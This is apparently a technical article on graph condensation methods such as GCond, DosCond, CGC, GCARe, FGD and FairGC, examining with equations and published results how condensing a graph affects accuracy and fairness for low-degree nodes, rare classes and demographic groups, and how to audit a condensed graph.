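GCond gives each synthetic node the features of a randomly chosen real node of the same class as a starting point. It then treats these features as numbers to adjust. It doesn't learn the edges separately. A small neural network (MLP) calculates the weight of the edge between synthetic nodes $i$ and $j$ from their features $x'_i$ and $x'_j$:

$$A'_{ij}=\text{Sigmoid}\left(\frac{\text{MLP}([x'_i;x'_j])+\text{MLP}([x'_j;x'_i])}{2}\right)$$

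The sigmoid function keeps the weight between 0 and 1, and averaging the two orders makes it the same in both directions. At the end, GCond deletes edges whose weights are below a threshold. This design has far fewer parameters than learning every edge directly, and on CiteSeer with 60 synthetic nodes it reached 70.6% accuracy, compared with 62.2% for direct learning.

The condensed graphs can look very different from the originals. Jin and colleagues published node and edge counts, from which it is easy to work out the average number of connections:

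| Graph | Nodes, original | Nodes, condensed | Connections per node, original | Connections per node, condensed | Homophily, original | Homophily, condensed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 2,708 | 70 | 4.0 | 60.8 | 0.81 | 0.79 |
| CiteSeer | 3,327 | 60 | 2.8 | 48.5 | 0.74 | 0.65 |
| Ogbn-arxiv | 169,343 | 454 | 13.8 | 14.8 | 0.65 | 0.07 |
| Flickr | 44,625 | 223 | 9.8 | 34.0 | 0.33 | 0.28 |
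| Reddit | 153,932 | 153 | 139.7 | 3.9 | 0.78 | 0.04 |

Many of the connections counted in condensed graphs may be weak, but the average synthetic paper in Cora is connected to most of the other 69, so the condensed graph has almost no nodes that resemble a paper with a single citation. The homophily figures for condensed graphs cover only edges with a weight of at least 0.5, and on Ogbn-arxiv and Reddit these edges almost always join nodes of different classes.

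The synthetic features can absorb information about the original edges, so these changes don't necessarily make the model worse. GCond-X, a version that learns no edges, came close to the full method in 11 of 15 tests. But because of these changes, a synthetic node's degree is a poor guide to the degree of the real nodes it represents.

A model might need to see low-degree nodes in training to treat them properly. Suppose again that friends share a class, and that an account's own score follows the same bell curve as its friends' scores. For an account with 25 friends, the best rule counts the friends' average 25 times as heavily as the account's own score. For an account with one friend, the best rule counts the two equally and is wrong 8% of the time. If every synthetic account is well connected, the model may learn something close to the 25-to-1 rule, which is wrong 15% of the time on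 accounts with one friend. This is an inference from how GNNs work. The GCond paper measures the change in connections but not its effect on low-degree nodes.

There is also direct evidence that condensation simplifies the data. In *Robust Graph Condensation via Classification Complexity Mitigation*, Luo, Sun and colleagues (2025) used GCond to condense Cora to 70 nodes, 2.6% of its size. Three measures of how hard the classes are to separate fell by 89% on average. One was the intrinsic dimension, the smallest number of coordinates that can describe the data. Some of this drop is unavoidable, since any 70 points fit in a space of at most 69 dimensions and Cora's papers have 1,433 features. Luo and colleagues regard the simplification as useful, and it probably is for typical nodes. They don't break down the results by class or degree, so the simplification could also include the loss of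 rare patterns.

### Matching the gradients

GCond learns by comparing how the two graphs would train the same model. This relay model is usually SGC, a simplified GCN without non-linear functions between layers. A round of condensation goes as follows:

1. GCond gives the relay model random starting weights.
2. For each class, it takes a batch of real nodes with a sample of their neighbours, and a batch of synthetic nodes with all of theirs.
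3. It calculates the gradient of the loss on each batch, which is the direction in which that batch would change the relay model's weights.
4. It adds up the differences between real and synthetic gradients over all classes, then adjusts either the synthetic features or the edge network to reduce the total.
5. It trains the relay model for a few steps on the synthetic graph and returns to step 2.

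After a set number of repetitions, GCond starts again with new random weights, so that the condensed graph doesn't suit only one starting point. In symbols, it minimises

$$\mathbb{E}_{\theta_0}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} D\left(\nabla_\theta\mathcal{L}(\text{GNN}_{\theta_t}(A',X'),Y'),\ \nabla_\theta\mathcal{L}(\text{GNN}_{\theta_t}(A,X),Y)\right)\right]$$

where $\theta_t$ is the relay model's weights at step $t$, $A$, $X$ and $Y$ are the real edges, features and labels, and $A'$, $X'$ and $Y'$ are the synthetic ones. The distance $D$ is one minus the cosine similarity between matching columns of the two gradients, added up over all columns and layers. It therefore compares the gradients' directions and ignores their lengths.

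The gradient for a class is an average over its nodes, and a small graph can match that average without representing every node. Suppose moderators have labelled all the spammers in the earlier example, 90 who befriend strangers and ten who run a closed ring. Each of the 90 pushes the relay model's weights in the direction (1, 0), and each of the ten pushes them in the direction (0, 1). The average is (0.9, 0.1), and a single synthetic spammer that pushes in this direction has a matching loss of zero. However, this direction has a cosine similarity of 0.99 with that of the 90 common spammers but only 0.11 with that of the ring.

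GCond compares classes separately and gives each the same weight in the total, which offers classes some protection but does not protect low-degree nodes or unusual nodes within a class. Neighbour sampling also blurs differences in degree. If GCond samples ten neighbours per node in a social network, an account with 300 friends receives the same number of messages as an account with ten.

Choosing the final condensed graph can hide losses in the same way. The GCondenser benchmark keeps the graph with the highest overall accuracy on the validation nodes. This rule would usually pick a graph that is slightly better for common classes over one that is much better for a rare class. An engineer could instead choose the graph with the highest worst-group accuracy, if the validation set has enough nodes in every group.

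### Faster methods

*Condensing Graphs via One-Step Gradient Matching* (Jin, Li and colleagues, 2022) introduced DosCond, which shortens the procedure by comparing gradients only at the relay model's random starting weights, so it never trains the relay model. The method is designed for classifying whole graphs, such as molecules, and the paper extends the theory to classifying nodes. DosCond also learns a probability for each edge and samples edges accordingly, so the condensed graphs have real edges instead of fractional weights. On one image dataset turned into graphs, it was 15 times as fast as matching over many steps.

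Skipping the later steps could remove the best chance of capturing rare patterns. At the start, the relay model's errors are about the same size on all 100 spammers, so the ring supplies about 10% of the total error. Once the relay model has learned the common kind of spam, its average error might be 0.05 on the 90 common spammers and 0.6 on the ring. The ring would then supply 57% of the total, which would push GCond's synthetic graph strongly towards it. DosCond never reaches that stage. Its theoretical guarantee assumes that the gradients differ most at the start, which would be false in this example. Jin and colleagues don't test this for rare patterns, so the example only describes a risk.

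GCDM doesn't use gradients of the relay model's classification loss at all. It compares the average representation of each class's real nodes with the average for its synthetic nodes:

$$\min_{A',X'}\ \sum_c r_c\,\max_{\theta_c}\left\lVert \frac{1}{|V_c|}\sum_{i\in V_c} h_i-\frac{1}{|V'_c|}\sum_{j\in V'_c} h'_j\right\rVert^2$$

Here $V_c$ and $V'_c$ are the real and synthetic nodes in class $c$, and $h_i$ and $h'_j$ are their representations. GCDM searches for relay weights $\theta_c$ that maximize the difference, then adjusts the synthetic graph to reduce it. In one test, 50 passes through the data took 1,782 seconds with GCDM and 5,960 seconds with GCond.

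The factor $r_c$ is the class's share of the nodes, so a mismatch in a class with a 10% share counts 20 times as much as an equal mismatch in a class with a 0.5% share. A rare class may get no synthetic node, and if it does get one, GCDM gives little weight to that node's accuracy. The average also leaves out how widely a class's nodes are spread.

Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking and Accelerating Graph Condensation*, argue that the main earlier methods all reduce to matching class averages. Their method, CGC, gives each synthetic node its own target. It spreads the real features along the real edges without training, then splits the nodes of each class into as many clusters as that class has synthetic nodes. Each synthetic node represents the average of one cluster, and CGC connects synthetic nodes that are similar. On Ogbn-arxiv with 454 synthetic nodes, CGC took 9 seconds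 and reached 66.4% accuracy, while GCond took about four hours and reached 63.2%.

Clusters should preserve more variety than a single class average, but they can still lose a small pattern. For example, a class might have two synthetic nodes and 1,000 real ones, of which 480 have a score of 0, 480 have a score of 2 and 40 have a score of 5. K-means, a standard clustering method, minimises the total squared distance to the cluster centres. Merging the 40 unusual nodes with the group at 2 adds 332 to the total, while merging the two large groups adds 960. K-means therefore merges the unusual nodes with the group at 2, and the centre that represents them is at about 2.2.

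CGC also gives more weight to nodes that a simple classifier recognises confidently. This filters out noise, but low-degree nodes and spammers with mostly genuine friends are probably harder to recognise, so they would count less. However, before clustering, CGC adds training examples from classes with high error rates, which may improve the synthetic nodes of those classes. This doesn't increase the number of synthetic nodes in those classes, because CGC keeps the original class proportions. Gao and colleagues report overall accuracy, so the net effect on small groups is unknown.

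### Why group membership disappears

A synthetic account has features, a class and weighted edges, but no region. It blends many accounts from both regions, so there is no single real account to copy a region from. Even if the platform kept region as a feature, condensation would treat it like any other number and might turn it into a fraction such as 0.37.

A penalty on the difference between northern and southern users can't work on a condensed graph, because it needs to know which training nodes belong to which region. A method that treats low-degree nodes differently needs a meaningful degree, and the synthetic nodes in the condensed Cora graph have about 61 connections each. Class weights still work, because every synthetic node has a label. Moslemi, Dashtbayaz and colleagues (2026) note in *Fair Dataset Distillation via Cross-Group Barycenter Alignment* that compressing image data also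 undermines fairness methods that need group labels, and conclude that fairness has to be part of the compression itself.

A condensation method could reserve synthetic nodes for each group, as GCond does for each class. But 40 classes and two regions make 80 combinations, so 90 nodes would allow little more than one each. Splitting each combination into three degree groups would make 240.

The model still makes predictions on the original graph, where low-degree accounts have few neighbours regardless of how the model was trained. Any harm from condensation therefore adds to the ordinary degree gap. Gao, Yu and colleagues report in their survey that heavy compression often amplifies bias in the data, and the experiments in *GCARe* and *FairGC* measure this for particular groups.

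### Group size and group position

Research on images offers a more detailed account of the causes. Moslemi and colleagues studied dataset distillation, the equivalent of condensation for images, and started from the average that most methods try to match. If group $a$ makes up a share $\pi_a$ of a class and has an average representation $\Phi_a$, the synthetic data moves towards $\sum_a\pi_a\Phi_a$. With two groups, the distance between this target and group $a$ is

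$$(1-\pi_a)\,\lVert\Phi_a-\Phi_b\rVert$$

If the groups' averages are 1 apart and the smaller group has a 20% share, the target is 0.8 from the smaller group's average and 0.2 from the larger group's. The mismatch depends on both the groups' sizes and the distance between their averages, so size doesn't matter if the averages are the same.

To test this, Moslemi and colleagues used photographs in ten classes, where one group of images was in colour and the other in greyscale. They varied the share of the larger group while keeping the separation between groups fixed, then did the reverse. The table gives the largest gap in recall between the two groups in any class, in points, for models trained on the full data and on 50 synthetic images per class:

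| Setting | Full data | Ordinary distillation | COBRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Larger group has 60% | 14.1 | 27.1 | 8.5 |
| Larger group has 85% | 52.6 | 78.5 | 13.3 |
| 80%, no separation | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 80%, slight separation | 27.3 | 46.1 | 8.4 |
| 80%, greatest separation | 59.0 | 74.9 | 19.5 |

COBRA replaces the target with a point that doesn't depend on the groups' sizes. In its standard form, this point is the average of the group averages, with equal weights. With two groups, the target is halfway between them. With three groups at 0, 0 and 1, it is at 0.33, twice as far from the isolated group as from the others. Equal weights therefore reduce the problem of position but don't remove it.

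Moslemi and colleagues also say that distillation amplifies any bias in the original data, and does so more with fewer synthetic images, but their own results do not all fit this. On BFFHQ, a set of face photographs, the gap was 64.0 points with the full data and 44.8 with ten synthetic images per class. On the colour and greyscale images, the gap grew from 56 to 83 points as the number of synthetic images per class rose from 10 to 100. Models trained on very few images did poorly overall, which may have left less room for a gap.

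Small groups can fare worse even when the compressed data consists of real examples. In *FairCore*, Bukkapatnam, Karuturi and colleagues studied coresets, small weighted selections from a dataset. They proved that if examples are selected only for a good overall fit, the extra error for a group is at least proportional to $\rho/m$, where $m$ is the number of selected examples and $\rho$ is the size of the whole dataset divided by the size of the group. All else equal, this lower bound is ten times as high for a group with a 5% share of the data as for one with a 50% share. On three multilingual text benchmarks, taking groups into account when selecting examples raised worst-group accuracy by up to 14.2 points over random selection.

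High-degree nodes can contribute more than low-degree nodes to the gradient that GCond tries to match, even though low-degree nodes are usually the majority. This is because SGC uses symmetric scaling, so a node's contribution to the gradient grows roughly with the square root of its degree. Suppose a class has 80 nodes of degree 1 and 20 nodes of degree 25, with errors of the same size. The low-degree nodes contribute 80 × 1 = 80 and the high-degree nodes contribute 20 × 5 = 100, so a fifth of the nodes supply more than half of the gradient. This is only a calculation, and it would not hold for a relay model with the averaging filter, which doesn't shrink the representations of low-degree nodes.

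## Testing and repairing condensed graphs

The survey by Luo and colleagues lists only three methods for condensing a graph fairly: GCARe, Fair Graph Distillation and FairGC. The papers that introduced them also contain most of the direct measurements of whether condensation widens the gaps between groups. Only *GCARe* measures gaps by node degree. The other two papers compare people by gender, region, age, race or the continent where they work. None of the three papers reports recall for each class, so the harm to rare classes such as spam remains a theoretical prediction.

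### Hiding a node's group from the relay model

Mao, Fan and Li, who developed GCARe, start from the idea that the relay model is a bottleneck. GCond and DosCond adjust the condensed graph only through the relay model's gradients, so a relay model that treats some groups worse may pass the problem on. GCARe tries to make the relay model's representations useless for telling the groups apart. It adds a simple linear classifier, the discriminator, which takes the representation of a real node and guesses the node's group. The two models then compete over one loss:

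$$\max_\theta\ \min_f\ -\sum_{v}\log f(h_v)_{s_v}$$

Here $h_v$ is the representation that the relay model, with weights $\theta$, gives to real node $v$, and $s_v$ is the node's group. The discriminator $f$ outputs a probability for each group. With three degree groups of equal size, a discriminator with no information about a node's group gives each group a probability of 1/3, and its loss averages 1.10 per node. The loss for a node falls to 0.11 if the discriminator gives the right group a probability of 90%.

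In each round, GCARe first holds the relay model fixed and adjusts the condensed graph to match the gradients, as GCond does. It then trains the discriminator to guess better, and finally changes the relay model's weights to make the guesses worse. When the groups are based on degree, this requires no personal data.

Mao, Fan and Li condensed four graphs with GCond and DosCond, with and without GCARe, and trained a GCN on each result. The relay model was SGC. The gaps below are averages over five seeds, in percentage points:

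| Graph and measure | Full graph | GCond | GCond with GCARe | DosCond | DosCond with GCARe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora, degree groups, Δacc | 8.95 | 9.80 | 9.56 | 9.43 | 9.07 |
| Ogbn-arxiv, degree groups, Δacc | 22.04 | 31.36 | 30.22 | 31.79 | 29.85 |
| Credit, age, ΔSP | 10.23 | 11.21 | 10.98 | 13.99 | 10.90 |
| Credit, age, ΔEO | 8.21 | 8.87 | 8.74 | 11.39 | 8.82 |
| Recidivism, race, ΔSP | 3.59 | 4.47 | 3.98 | 4.76 | 4.68 |
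| Recidivism, race, ΔEO | 1.21 | 3.40 | 2.52 | 3.45 | 3.43 |

Condensation widened every gap in the table. GCARe narrowed all of them, but often by very little. On Ogbn-arxiv, GCond added 9.32 points to the gap between the best and worst of the five degree groups, and GCARe removed 1.14 of those points, or 12%. It removed 20% of the gap that DosCond added. Each group has at least 7,029 test papers, so the standard error of a gap is below one point, and test-set noise does not explain the extra 9 points.

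Overall accuracy on Ogbn-arxiv also fell, from 71.21% on the full graph to 59.23% with GCond and 59.37% with GCARe. If the same groups had the highest and lowest accuracy before and after condensation, the lowest group lost about 9 points more than the highest. The paper doesn't report each group's accuracy, so the size of the lowest group's drop is unknown.

There may be nothing to repair on Cora. GCond added 0.85 points to the gap, and GCARe removed 0.24. One test paper accounts for at least 0.25 points in each of the three degree groups, so GCARe's average improvement is smaller than the effect of one paper.

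I doubt an adversary would narrow a degree gap much, because hiding a node's degree doesn't give the node more neighbours to average over. SGC also applies the same weights to every node, so it can't enlarge only the shrunken representations of low-degree nodes. It can only rely more on features that reveal less about degree.

The gains for demographic groups are inconsistent across condensation methods. With GCond, the clearest gains are on Recidivism, a graph of criminal defendants, where ΔSP fell from 4.47 to 3.98 and ΔEO from 3.40 to 2.52. One passage in the paper attributes these numbers to Credit, but the results table and the introduction both give them for Recidivism. With GCond, GCARe reduced ΔSP by 0.49 points on Recidivism and 0.23 on Credit, whereas with DosCond it reduced ΔSP by 0.08 on Recidivism and 3.09 on Credit. Chance is a plausible explanation for this reversal, and the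 paper doesn't report the spread between seeds.

Mao, Fan and Li also tried a simpler repair, a penalty on the difference between each group's rate of predictions and the overall rate. It sometimes did better than GCARe, as on Credit with DosCond, where it reduced ΔSP to 10.10, compared with 10.90 for GCARe. They also warn that adversarial training is unstable, and that when there are many groups, a batch drawn from one class may miss some of them.

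### Condensation doesn't always widen the gap

Gao and colleagues write in their survey that heavy condensation tends to amplify bias, and Luo and colleagues say that condensed graphs were less fair in every setting they compared. Their comparison covers six models but only one graph, Credit, and reuses figures from an earlier study. They also misprint the full-graph ΔSP for GraphSAGE as 9.55 instead of 6.22, which makes condensation look like an improvement in that row.

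The earlier study, *Fair Graph Distillation* (2023) by Feng, Jiang and colleagues, had mixed results of its own. They tested five graphs with three GNNs, three times each. The table shows their results for a GCN, including those with their repair, FGD. AUC is the chance that the model ranks a random member of the positive class above a random member of the other class, so 50% is no better than guessing.

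| Graph and groups | AUC: full graph | AUC: condensed | AUC: FGD | ΔSP: full graph | ΔSP: condensed | ΔSP: FGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pokec-z, region | 78.2% | 70.3% | 70.5% | 4.13 | 2.84 | 1.75 |
| Pokec-n, region | 78.2% | 51.1% | 63.8% | 0.59 | 4.02 | 0.66 |
| German, gender | 74.3% | 57.8% | 57.9% | 4.80 | 5.38 | 1.93 |
| Credit, age | 75.9% | 68.8% | 68.9% | 5.41 | 12.04 | 4.94 |
| Recidivism, race | 97.8% | 72.0% | 75.8% | 6.52 | 2.68 | 0.54 |

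Ordinary condensation more than doubled ΔSP on Credit but reduced it by about a third on Pokec-z. Across all three GNNs, it raised ΔSP in nine of the fifteen comparisons and ΔEO in eight, and lowered them in the rest. With every GNN, fairness worsened on Credit and improved on Recidivism, which suggests that the graph matters more than the model.

The gap on Recidivism shrank, but the GCN's accuracy also fell from 94.5% to 70.9%, which leaves less room for a gap. When Mao, Fan and Li tested a GCN on the same dataset, it lost only about one point of accuracy and its gap widened. The rise on Pokec-n is just as hard to interpret, because a GCN with an AUC of 51% is barely better than chance.

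Feng and colleagues left the sensitive attribute out of the features, so the condensation method could not copy it directly. The larger age gap on Credit must have come through the other features or the edges. However, the edges in Credit, German and Recidivism connect people with similar features, whether or not they know each other, and only the two Pokec graphs contain friendships.

Fair training methods didn't reliably solve the problem. FairGNN can still train on a condensed graph if its adversarial discriminator uses the real one. On Credit, its ΔSP was 6.2 points after training on the full graph and 12.3 after training on the condensed one. Feng and colleagues say that fairness became worse on Credit, German and Pokec-n with every such method, but in their own table, ΔSP on German fell from 8.5 points to 1.8 with InFoRM, a method for individual fairness.

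Individual unfairness was the only measure that got worse on all five graphs. With InFoRM, the score rose by a factor of about 6 on German and more than 400 on Recidivism. Such scores can depend on the scale of the model's outputs, so the size of these increases means little.

### Estimating the groups of synthetic nodes

FGD tackles the missing group labels by guessing them. It compares a synthetic node's representation $z'$ with the representations of the real people in each group, which form the rows of a matrix $Z_s$. It looks for the combination of group $s$ that comes closest to $z'$, with a penalty on using large amounts of anyone, and measures what is left over. In an equivalent form, the remainder and the estimated probability of belonging to the group are

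$$p_s=\left(I+\gamma Z_s^\top Z_s\right)^{-1}z', \qquad \pi_s=\frac{e^{-\lambda\lVert p_s\rVert}}{e^{-\lambda\lVert p_0\rVert}+e^{-\lambda\lVert p_1\rVert}}$$

where $\gamma$ and $\lambda$ are settings. A small remainder means that the node resembles the group.

Suppose each user's representation has two numbers, and northern users vary mostly in the first and southern users in the second. Let $Z_s^\top Z_s$ have 9 and 1 on its diagonal for the north, 1 and 9 for the south, and zeros elsewhere, with $\gamma=1$ and $\lambda=5$. A synthetic user at (1, 0) leaves a remainder of 1/10 = 0.1 for the north and 1/2 = 0.5 for the south, which gives an 88% chance of being northern. That chance is 12% for a synthetic user at (0, 1) and 50% for one at (0.7, 0.7).

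The penalty, which Feng and colleagues call coherence, is the variance of these probabilities across the synthetic nodes. It is 0.145 for the users at 88% and 12%, and zero for two users at 50%. FGD adds the penalty to the gradient-matching loss for the raw features and also for the representations after each layer, because message passing can bring in group information that the features lack.

The variance can be zero even when the condensed graph underrepresents one group. If every synthetic user looked 90% northern, the variance would be zero, but the south would hardly appear in the training data. The penalty can also remove useful information, because synthetic nodes from different classes should differ in their estimated region if region is related to the class.

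Feng and colleagues try to prove that the average representation of the synthetic nodes equals that of the real nodes, but the equations in their proof also have other solutions. For example, if two equally common real classes have average representations of −1 and +1, synthetic classes with averages of 4 and 6 produce the same average gradients in the proof, although their overall average is 5 instead of 0. The real and synthetic averages are close together in plots for the Credit dataset, so the result may still hold in practice.

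FGD has a better record as a repair than GCARe. It lowered ΔSP in all fifteen comparisons and ΔEO in fourteen, usually with little change in AUC. The improvements are noisy, though. On Credit with a GCN, ΔSP fell from 12.0 (standard deviation 5.4) to 4.9 (standard deviation 4.8) after the repair. With three runs each, the 7.1-point difference has a standard error of about 4.2.

Some of the smallest gaps probably come from models that make the same prediction for nearly everyone. If a share $p$ of people belong to the positive class and a model puts everyone in it, accuracy is $p$ and F1 is $2p/(1+p)$. On German, an SGC trained on the FGD graph had an accuracy of 70.06% and an F1 of 82.36%, close to the 82.39% the formula gives for that accuracy. The model apparently classified almost every applicant as a good credit risk, so its ΔEO of 0.28 points is weak evidence of fairness.

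The same thing may happen when engineers raise the penalty's weight. On Recidivism, raising it from 0.04 to 1.0 reduced AUC from 74.75% to 65.35% and brought both ΔSP and ΔEO to exactly 0.00. Real predictions almost never produce two gaps of exactly zero. Feng and colleagues also plotted AUC and the gap together over a range of settings, which is more informative than reporting one favourable setting. FGD had the best trade-off on all five graphs.

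### A fair condensed graph or a fairer model?

In *FairGC*, Gao and colleagues give every synthetic node a group as well as a class. The method copies the shares of each class and each group from the training data. The abstract describes this as matching the joint distribution, but the formulas match the two sets of shares separately. Suppose half of 100 users are northern, half work in one field, and 40 of the 50 people in that field are northern. Separate matching guarantees 50 northerners and 50 people in the field, but not how many northerners work in the field. If the method assigned regions at random, that number would be about 25 instead of 40. This might well lower ΔSP, but by removing the link between region and field that exists in the original data.

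FairGC then starts from sampled real features and adjusts them until a small neural network classifies the synthetic nodes well. The loss for this step doesn't compare synthetic nodes with real ones, as gradient matching does, and it doesn't involve the groups. FairGC next connects similar synthetic nodes and extracts eigenvectors from the resulting graph, a step Gao and colleagues call spectral encoding. The eigenvectors describe the graph's broad shape, for example which nodes belong to the same large cluster.

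The last part is a new downstream model, whose layers combine each node's features with the spectral information without averaging over neighbours. For the first 40 passes through the data, the model trains on softened labels of 0.95 and 0.05 instead of 1 and 0. The loss does not use any sensitive attribute. Leaving out message passing may matter more than any of the named components, because averaging over neighbours can reintroduce information about a deleted attribute.

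Gao and colleagues condensed the Pokec graphs and AMiner-L, a co-authorship network, to 5% of their nodes, and Credit to 1%. FairGC had the smallest ΔSP and ΔEO in all six tests, and its accuracy was within 0.2 points of the best method's. The comparison includes only condensation methods, not a model trained on the full graph, so it can't show that condensation amplified unfairness, although the paper repeatedly claims it did.

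The ablation, which removes parts of the method in turn, suggests where the improvement comes from. One variant keeps the new model but uses ordinary condensation. The table gives ΔSP, with the GCond figures from the main results:

| Graph and groups | GCond | Ordinary condensation, new model | Full FairGC | Share of the reduction from the new model alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pokec-n, gender | 6.01 | 0.48 | 0.40 | 99% |
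| Pokec-n, region | 3.81 | 0.67 | 0.58 | 97% |
| Pokec-z, gender | 5.40 | 2.23 | 0.82 | 69% |
| Pokec-z, region | 3.35 | 1.86 | 0.10 | 46% |
| Credit, age | 0.59 | 0.42 | 0.20 | 44% |
| AMiner-L, continent | 8.06 | 1.56 | 1.06 | 93% |

On Pokec-n and AMiner-L, the new model accounts for nearly all of the gain. The new condensation step may contribute more on Pokec-z and Credit, but the paper never tests it alone. The variant without the new model should isolate that step, but it reproduces GCond's results almost exactly, so it appears to be GCond itself. Training an ordinary GCN on FairGC's condensed graph, or the new model on the full graph, would separate the effects of the two.

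Moslemi and colleagues point out that whoever condenses a dataset usually doesn't know which model will be trained on it, so the data should work fairly for a wide range of models. A method that depends on its own downstream model doesn't meet that need.

Results on Credit also need careful interpretation. About 78% of the clients in the original credit-card data did not default, so a model that predicts "no default" for everyone would be about 78% accurate and have fairness gaps of zero. FairGC reached 77.94% accuracy with a ΔSP of 0.20 and a ΔEO of 0.22, and GCond reached 77.77% with gaps below one point. Both results are very close to what that model would get. Near-uniform predictions may also explain why DosCond's ΔSP on Credit is 0.96 in *FairGC* but 13.99 in *GCARe*. The two papers condensed the graph to different sizes, and the models in *GCARe* evidently didn't give everyone the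 same prediction.

### How to test a condensed graph

The first test is to compare a model trained on the condensed graph with one trained on the full graph, which rarely adds much computation. Gupta, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that gradient matching already involves training on the full dataset, and therefore takes more computation than ordinary training. They list fairness as a desirable property of a condensed graph, but found that researchers had investigated it for almost none of the existing methods.

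Besides the usual measures for each group, the auditor should record the share of nodes that each model assigns to each class, to catch any model that gives every node the same prediction.

A second comparison should hold overall accuracy constant, because a less accurate model may have a different gap for reasons unrelated to condensation. It may be impossible for a condensed graph to match full-graph accuracy. In *GC4NC*, a benchmark of condensation methods (Gong, Ni and colleagues, 2024), GCond reached 60.5%, 63.9% and 64.2% on Ogbn-arxiv at three increasing sizes, compared with 71.4% for the full graph. It is easier to use a less accurate baseline. In the same benchmark, a random 0.5% sample of real papers gave 60.2%, and averaging the features of each class gave 59.6% at 0.05%. Both are close to GCond's 60.5% at 0.05%, so comparing the three would be a good test.

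Suppose the low-degree and high-degree groups are equally large, and the auditor gets these invented results:

| Training data | Low-degree | High-degree | Overall | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full graph | 60% | 82% | 71% | 22 points |
| Random sample of real nodes | 46% | 74% | 60% | 28 points |
| Condensed graph | 44.5% | 75.5% | 60% | 31 points |

The condensed graph adds 9 points to the gap, but 6 of them also appear when the model trains on a small random sample, so only 3 are specific to condensation. A fairness penalty aimed at the condensation process might therefore reduce the gap less than a larger condensed graph or a more accurate method would. GEOM, which matches whole training runs instead of single gradients, reached 64.9% accuracy on Ogbn-arxiv at the smallest size in the benchmark by Gong and colleagues. For low-degree users, the gap would still be 9 points wider than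 with the full graph, so that comparison is the one that matters when deciding whether to use the model.

Random variation enters twice, once when the method builds the condensed graph and again when a model trains on it. The experiments in *Graph Data Condensation via Self-expressive Graph Structure Reconstruction* (2024) deal with this by building five condensed graphs for each setting and testing each one ten times. That is not the same as 50 independent results. If the gap varies between condensed graphs with a standard deviation of 3 points, and between training runs on one graph with a standard deviation of 1, the standard error of the average is

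$$\sqrt{\frac{3^2}{5}+\frac{1^2}{50}}\approx 1.3$$

Treating all 50 results as independent would give about 0.45. More condensed graphs would help far more than more training runs.

The auditor should also test several sizes, since a repair may work at only one. *GCARe* and *FairGC* each report one size per graph. Node count is a poor measure of size, as Gupta and colleagues argue, because edges use memory too. By their formula, with two bytes for each feature and one byte for each end of an edge, 90 synthetic papers with 128 features each use about 23 kB. If every paper connects to every other, the edges add 16 kB. A graph of 150 papers without edges would use about as much memory, and might have room for more of the rare classes.

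Next comes the downstream model. Liu and colleagues found in *GCondenser* that a graph condensed from a large dataset often performs worse when the model trained on it differs from the one it was made for. Fairness can change as well. Mao, Fan and Li trained six types of model on the same condensed Credit graphs, made with DosCond and with GCARe:

| Downstream model | Accuracy: DosCond | Accuracy: GCARe | ΔSP: DosCond | ΔSP: GCARe |
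|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCN | 74.3% | 75.0% | 13.99 | 10.90 |
| GraphSAGE | 74.7% | 74.0% | 10.35 | 7.47 |
| SGC | 74.6% | 75.8% | 14.69 | 14.76 |
| Network without edges | 74.6% | 75.0% | 11.65 | 8.70 |
| APPNP | 75.1% | 75.6% | 15.11 | 13.11 |
| Cheby | 77.8% | 78.1% | 11.60 | 6.54 |

ΔSP varies by almost 5 points between models trained on the same DosCond graph, which is more than GCARe improved it in five of the six cases. GCARe had no effect on ΔSP for SGC, which is surprising because SGC was also the relay model that GCARe regularised. If condensed graphs inherit their bias from the relay model, SGC should have benefited most. The network without edges still had a ΔSP of 11.65, so much of the age gap seems to come from the synthetic features. The paper gives a full-graph result only for GCN (10.23), so it is unclear whether condensation widened the other models' gaps.

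The auditor must use validation nodes to choose the condensed graph and the strength of any penalty. Gong and colleagues found that some earlier studies had chosen their condensed graph by its test results, which makes the method look better than it is. The temptation to do this is greater with a fairness repair, because one of many runs can easily show a small fairness gap by chance.

If a condensed graph fails the test, the platform can still use it to narrow hundreds of model designs to perhaps ten, then train those ten on the full graph and compare their degree gaps there. The final model then has no condensation gap of its own. Two or three designs that did well on low-degree accounts are worth adding to the shortlist, even if their overall accuracy on the condensed graph was slightly lower.

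## Checking whether the gaps fall on particular groups of people

An audit by degree and class does not show whether the filter makes more mistakes about people from one region, or about women. That depends partly on who the low-degree users are and partly on errors unrelated to degree.

### How much of a regional gap comes from degree

A degree gap becomes a regional gap when one region has a larger share of low-degree users, as in the earlier example of north and south. Suppose accuracy is 70% for low-degree users and 90% for high-degree users in every region, and low-degree users make up 90% of region A and 60% of region B. Accuracy is then 72% in A and 78% in B, even if the model never uses region. The 6-point gap is the 20-point degree gap multiplied by the 30-point difference in the share of low-degree users (20 × 0.3).

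The model may also do worse on one region's users at the same degree:

| Region | Share with a low degree | Accuracy, low-degree | Accuracy, high-degree | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 64% | 86% | 66.2% |
| B | 60% | 72% | 90% | 79.2% |

If $p_{gk}$ is the share of region $g$'s users in degree group $k$, and $a_{gk}$ is the accuracy on them, the 13-point gap splits exactly into two parts:

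$$a_B-a_A=\sum_k (p_{Bk}-p_{Ak})\,\frac{a_{Ak}+a_{Bk}}{2}+\sum_k (a_{Bk}-a_{Ak})\,\frac{p_{Ak}+p_{Bk}}{2}$$

The first sum is the part due to degree. The average degree gap is 20 points, so this part is again 20 × 0.3 = 6 points. The second sum compares the regions at the same degree and is 8 × 0.75 + 4 × 0.25 = 7 points.

A degree repair that helps both regions equally removes only the first part of the gap. If it raised accuracy on low-degree users by 20 points in both regions, region A would reach 84.2% and region B 91.2%, leaving a gap of 7 points.

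### Gaps that remain without the attribute

*Say No to the Discrimination* (Dai and Wang, 2020) compared a network that uses only node features with a GCN on the same people. The models predicted the working field of Pokec users and whether each of 403 NBA players, linked through Twitter, earned more than the median salary. Region was available for only 200 of the roughly 67,000 users in each Pokec extract, so it is very unlikely to have been an ordinary input feature.

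| Graph and groups | Edges within a group | Accuracy: features only | Accuracy: GCN | ΔSP: features only | ΔSP: GCN | ΔEO: features only | ΔEO: GCN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pokec-z, region | 95% | 65.3% | 70.2% | 3.8 | 9.9 | 2.2 | 9.1 |
| Pokec-n, region | 96% | 63.1% | 70.5% | 3.3 | 9.6 | 7.1 | 12.8 |
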